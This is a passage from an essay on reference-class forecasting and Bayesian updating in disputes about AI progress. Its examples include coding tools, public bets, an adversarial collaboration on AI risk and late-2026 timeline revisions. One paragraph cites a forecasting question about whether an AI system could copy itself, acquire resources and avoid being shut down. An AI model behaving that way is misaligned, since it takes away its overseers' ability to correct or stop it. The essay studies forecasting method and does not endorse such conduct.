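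A third defender argued that people sometimes give a rough reference class too little weight. Some had argued that human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power, because AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached insect-level computing power. But the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had each compared AI with insects decades earlier, and Bostrom had dated insect-level AI to the 1970s. If observers keep forming the same impression of very different systems, the impression is weak evidence. Someone replied that Bostrom's remark may have been little more than a joke, which would make the class even smaller.

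The more moderate proposal seems right. The term is still useful when people use it to mean the statistics of similar cases, and a listener can check whether they do by asking for the cases. Davidson could have supplied a dated list. Someone who merely feels that AI forecasts sound far-fetched could not, and any percentage they based on that feeling would be a guess.

### Reference class tennis

When two people each have a favorite class, the argument can turn into what Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". *The Outside View isn’t magic* describes it as opposing sides insisting or denying that some example belongs in the class. Yudkowsky's 2010 post shows the game being played over AI that improves itself:

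| Player | Reference class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A LessWrong user called taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing much will happen, because such beliefs have never come true |
| Robin Hanson | Past jumps in the rate of growth, such as farming and industry | The whole economy will double every week or two |
| Yudkowsky, to show that he could play too | The origin of life and the beginning of human design | Forecasts that things will go on much as before will be far too cautious |

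The three forecasts differ so widely that, whatever happens, one of the forecasters will be able to say afterward that AI resembled his reference class all along. He could compare AI to a failed prophecy if nothing happens, or to the origin of life if a single AI races ahead of the world. None of the three had a rule for choosing a class beforehand, so the result would not show that anyone had chosen well.

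Yudkowsky preferred to drop the comparisons and reason about causes, even if that gave only weak and vague predictions. He also objected to how Hanson presented his forecast in 2008. Hanson had told readers to expect "excuses" for why AI would be an exception, and suggested that people prefer the inside view because it lets them show off what they know. Anyone who then pointed to a real difference between AI and farming would seem to be making excuses.

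Hanson replied that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and was hardly trying to end the conversation, and Yudkowsky agreed that he usually wasn't. Hanson also argued that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Outside views use concepts close to what anyone can observe, such as population or output, while inside views use deeper concepts and longer chains of reasoning. He wanted Yudkowsky to show how well forecasts had done when they relied on concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". This is a fair request, because people who reason about causes still have to choose which ones to consider, and can pick those that suit a conclusion.

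Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would happen if humans met aliens. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why we shouldn't instead extrapolate from the trend of such contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. Both were using the same history, so more examples of contact would not have settled the disagreement.

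In a dispute over AI coding tools, a skeptic might cite web page builders, and an opponent might answer with compilers, which succeeded. The skeptic says that compilers only translate, and cites expert systems. The opponent says that expert systems couldn't learn, and cites the internet. Each reply may be reasonable, but neither person has changed their forecast.

If someone's forecast depends on a reference class, giving up that class should change the forecast. Suppose a skeptic puts a 15% chance on a large fall in programming jobs by averaging two classes, one with a rate of 5% and the other with a rate of 25%. If an opponent persuades the skeptic that the first class doesn't apply, the forecast should rise to 25%. If the skeptic finds a new class the next day and gets 15% again, the skeptic probably had the number before choosing the classes.

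## Settling a dispute over which class applies

Someone who arrives at the same forecast whichever reference class they use won't be moved by another precedent. But the two sides of a dispute can agree beforehand on what would count against each of them. They could do this in seven steps:

1. Choose one outcome variable at a time, and agree who will measure it and on what date.
2. Write a membership rule for each class before counting any cases. The rule can use only facts that people knew before each case turned out.
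3. Let each side add any case that fits the other side's rule.
4. State the cause that produced the outcome in the past cases and should produce it again.
5. Find something that people will be able to observe within a year or two, and about which the classes disagree.
6. Write down the probability that each class gives to that observation.
7. When the date arrives, shift weight toward the class that gave the actual result the higher probability.

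The last step is the same multiplication of odds that updates Davidson's prior. For two classes A and B,

odds of A to B afterward = odds of A to B before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. Suppose two friends disagree about a new restaurant near a university. One groups it with student cafés, 80% of which lose half their takings in August. The other groups it with office lunch places, where the figure is 20%. If they begin with even odds and the restaurant loses half its takings, the Bayes factor is 4 and there is now an 80% chance that student cafés are the right class. Cheng's method compares classes by how well they fit past cases, while this one compares how well they predict a new case. It therefore needs fewer finished cases, but the friends have to wait until August for the result.

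### The coding dispute from 2025 to 2026

If the skeptic and the opponent in the dispute over AI coding tools had followed these steps in January 2025, the skeptic's rule might have covered every product advertised as a way to create software without programmers. The opponent could then have added FORTRAN, which was advertised the same way.

The opponent might first have proposed "technologies that changed most industries", but that fails the second step because it includes only successes. A better rule would be "technologies whose promoters expected most industries to use them". That covers the internet and electric motors, but it also lets the skeptic add blockchains and 3D printing, which most firms still don't use.

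The skeptic's causal explanation could be that such tools only translate a plan a person has already worked out, so they stop being useful where the planning gets hard. The opponent's could be that a technology many industries want attracts enough money and users to keep improving until it can do harder work. Only the opponent's explanation gives us reason to expect coding tools to move beyond simple jobs within two years.

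The percentages in this table are illustrations. Each one assumes the results in the rows above it.

| Observation by the end of 2026 | Web-builder class | Internet class | Result | Bayes factor for the internet class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public model can finish, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours | 10% | 40% | Yes, up to 27 hours | 40/10 = 4 |
| AI writes more than half of the new code at a company with over 10,000 engineers | 30% | 60% | Yes, 75% at Google in April | 60/30 = 2 |
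| AI writes more than half of the merged code in a survey of many companies | 20% | 40% | No, about 30% in early 2026 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is at least 10% below its late-2022 level | 3% | 3% | No, 4% above it in June | 97/97 = 1 |

The four factors multiply to 6. Someone who began with even odds would now put 86% on the internet class. Two people who began at 80% and 20% would move to 96% and 60%. The gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 36, even though they never agreed on a starting point.

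The first two results both come from better models, so each row has to take the rows above it into account. Taken alone, the second result might have had a probability of 8% in the skeptic's class and 40% in the opponent's, a factor of 5. Multiplying that by the first row's factor of 4 would count the same progress twice and give 20 instead of 8.

When the two sides write the questions, they should name the company or survey and the date, because these choices can change the result. A question about Google favors the opponent, since Google builds AI models and its engineers get them early. The survey figure is nearly a year old. If a survey in December 2026 put the share above half, the factor in that row would be 2 and the total would be 16.

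Anyone who fills in such a table now already knows the results and can easily persuade themselves that one class implied them all along. Forecasts from the time help correct for this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions by experts, superforecasters, the public and himself. Most people on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected models to reach a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the panel's average, but models reached 53% a year early. Even people who expected a lot from AI might have given the first row less than 40%.

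Todd partly blames uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. His forecasts often fell between the new trend and the old one. Someone who had extended the faster trend might have given the first row 70%, and would now be ahead of both the skeptic and the opponent. A Bayes factor compares only the classes that people have proposed, so the winning class may still be a poor guide.

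### What the result leaves open

The fourth row, on employment, has a factor of 1 because neither precedent reduced programming jobs. Companies kept hiring programmers after page builders appeared, and hired many more because of the internet. The skeptic could drop the page-builder precedent and still expect programmers to keep their jobs. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so the lack of one doesn't favor anyone.

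An opponent who expects job losses needs a different class, such as occupations in which a machine came to do most of the work. That class includes telephone operators, but also bank tellers, whose numbers in the United States kept rising for decades after cash machines arrived. The payroll data could help decide between the two sides. So far, the gap in employment between exposed and less exposed occupations has appeared among young workers but not experienced ones. Suppose the skeptic gives a 15% chance that a similar gap will open among workers over 30 by the end of 2028, and the opponent gives 50%. If it opens, the odds shift by a factor of 3.3 toward the opponent. If it doesn't, they shift by a factor of 1.7 toward the skeptic.

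### Bets with written terms

People who disagree about AI have occasionally followed steps like these. Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance in sudden leaps, debated the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the smoother progress that most technologies have shown. They struggled to find a near-term question they disagreed on, but by early 2022 they had settled on whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

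Models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, so the Bayes factor was at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. If none had, it would have been about 1.1 in Christiano's favor. A factor of 2 moves an observer from even odds to about 67% for Yudkowsky's view, and this was the question the two had settled on after a long debate, despite their deep disagreement. Both had also thought this result unlikely.

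Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet at the end of 2024 that is still open. It lists ten tasks, including writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, since some of the tasks, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, have no exact test.

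### An organized attempt to find the cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the most systematic attempt, in which 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity this century worked together to find out why. The institute ran the project in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

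The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To measure how useful a question was, the researchers needed each participant's probability that the event would happen and their forecast of catastrophe if it did.

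The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the method with a made-up participant, Eve, who gives a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Eve would still give catastrophe a 3% chance after such an attack, so the cyberattack question has no value for Eve. It would be a small crux for a participant who made the same two forecasts but would raise the chance of catastrophe to 10% after an attack. To be consistent, that participant must lower it to about 1.8% if no attack comes, since 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 1.8% ≈ 3%.

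Neither group moved much toward the other. The researchers calculated that one of the best questions would, on average, close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. They found some evidence against the obvious explanations. Participants had engaged with and understood the opposing arguments, and the two groups' short-range forecasts were not very different.

The skeptics and the concerned participants differed mostly about the long run and about who had the burden of proof. The skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence for any forecast of extinction. That amounts to using a very broad reference class with a very low base rate. The concerned participants tended to think that people who build something more capable than themselves have to show that it is safe. Evidence from before 2030 couldn't do much to settle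 this disagreement. The study later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), with a subtitle that refers to the limits of the method.

The groups were closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included very severe harm short of extinction. The skeptics' median was then 30% and the concerned participants' was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also notes that some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing.

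### Common ground between two worldviews

Kapoor and Narayanan have tried a different approach with the team behind "AI 2027", writing down what both sides agree on. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that a compromise between the two positions is hard to find because each is a connected set of beliefs about causes. Someone who takes a few predictions from each may contradict themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

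Shifting weight between classes avoids this difficulty because it leaves each side's forecast intact and changes only our confidence in it. But the two sides also disagree about what would settle the dispute, since the AI Futures Project considers self-improving AI a crux and Kapoor and Narayanan do not.

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini organized a joint statement, which the magazine Asterisk published in late 2025. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, roughly a system that can do everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They expected models to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, while possibly still failing at some everyday tasks. Both thought AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

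If both sides expect benchmark scores to rise and daily life to change slowly until strong AGI arrives, observing either has a Bayes factor close to 1, which makes the dispute harder to settle early. The remaining question is whether strong AGI will come soon, and the best early evidence on that is how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Who changed their minds in November 2026

METR published such evidence on November 5, estimating that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Several well-known forecasters then moved their dates earlier.

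The AI Futures Project explained its reasoning in the most detail, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 2^0.8. In a forecast they had published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

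The group then reran the model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. This gave a median date of February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches this milestone when it would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the group's forecasters now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

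The size of the surprise depends on METR's estimate. At 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speedup of about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising under the old model. A result in the 4% tail of a model's predictions may also mean that the model is wrong, and filtering its simulations won't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with their model but reached no strong conclusions.

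The same group had revised its forecasts in both directions before. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for *AI 2027* because they thought it the single most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to around 2030 that November because progress was slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised that to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's dates were moving earlier again by April 2026.

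Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, followed the procedure more closely than most. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled thinking that very fast progress was plausible that year, perhaps with an eight-hour time horizon by August. Models fell well short. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, without any very large jump, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later roughly doubled the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%, after models began completing very large software tasks.

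Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides METR's estimate, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. His other main reason is progress in mathematics. AI went from struggling with high school competition problems in 2024 to solving, in 2026, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

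Patel's use of mathematics is an analogy from a single case, so it needs the causal test. He argues that AI did well in mathematics because answers there can be checked, and because persistence and a wide knowledge of neighboring fields count for a lot. AI research has the same features, since researchers can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an objection from Cindy Wu, who replied that the hard part is defining a measure that models can't game. Patel answered that some measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, already reflect general progress. He also conceded that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. The analogy passes the test for the parts of AI research that have good measures, but nobody yet knows how much of the field that includes.

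Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down.

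These forecasters relied on some of the same evidence, so their views are not independent. The AI Futures Project called METR's report its biggest single source of evidence, and Patel listed it first. Much of the shift therefore rests on one heavily redacted assessment of one company.

### Why Erdil still expects 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same evidence and keeps a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) featured Erdil and Kokotajlo on November 27. Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%.

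Erdil's main reason is doubt about a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI researchers find better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed data, which produces better AI researchers, and so on for many rounds. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this loop would continue for so long. The historical record doesn't help much, because AI software has improved while computing power was also growing fast, and nobody has seen how quickly it would have improved without that growth. METR's estimate is open to the same doubt, since a doubled rate of progress at a company that keeps adding computers doesn't show what would happen if it stopped adding them.

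Ramez Naam, who forecast the fall in solar power costs early, is also skeptical of self-improving AI, but he wrote *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) before METR published its estimate.

We will have some evidence on this dispute fairly soon. Suppose we take Kokotajlo's probability of an explosion before 2029 as 50% and Erdil's as 20%. If the explosion comes by then, the Bayes factor is 50/20, or 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favor. If it doesn't, the factor is 80/50, or 1.6 in Erdil's favor. Erdil also made predictions for 2027, including AI that can beat any game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo presumably expects these too, so they would not help us choose between the two forecasts.

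### When the procedure fails

The procedure fails when the classes' predictions differ only about the distant future. If both classes give the same probabilities to everything observable before 2035, every Bayes factor until then is 1 and the weights don't change. If the predictions differ only slightly, the weights change slowly. When each year's evidence favors one class by a factor of 1.1, moving from even odds to 10 to 1 takes about 24 years.

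Kapoor and Narayanan ran into this problem in their exchanges with the AI 2027 team. They said 2027 would look much like 2025, but declined to describe a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices people have not yet made. They also doubt that we would necessarily know AGI had been built, even after the fact, and nobody can score a forecast of an event that the two sides wouldn't recognize.

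Opponents can sometimes get around this by looking for early signs of the mechanism behind the distant outcome. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Given Anthropic's 26% figure, the second threshold could be close, although Claude may lead work without having substantially automated it.

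Sometimes no such sign exists, or the two sides can't agree on one. For example, the skeptic and the opponent might expect the same number of programming jobs every year through 2035 but very different numbers in 2045. The only honest option then is for them to publish both forecasts with the weights they started from. Someone choosing a career would do best to look for one that holds up reasonably well under either forecast.
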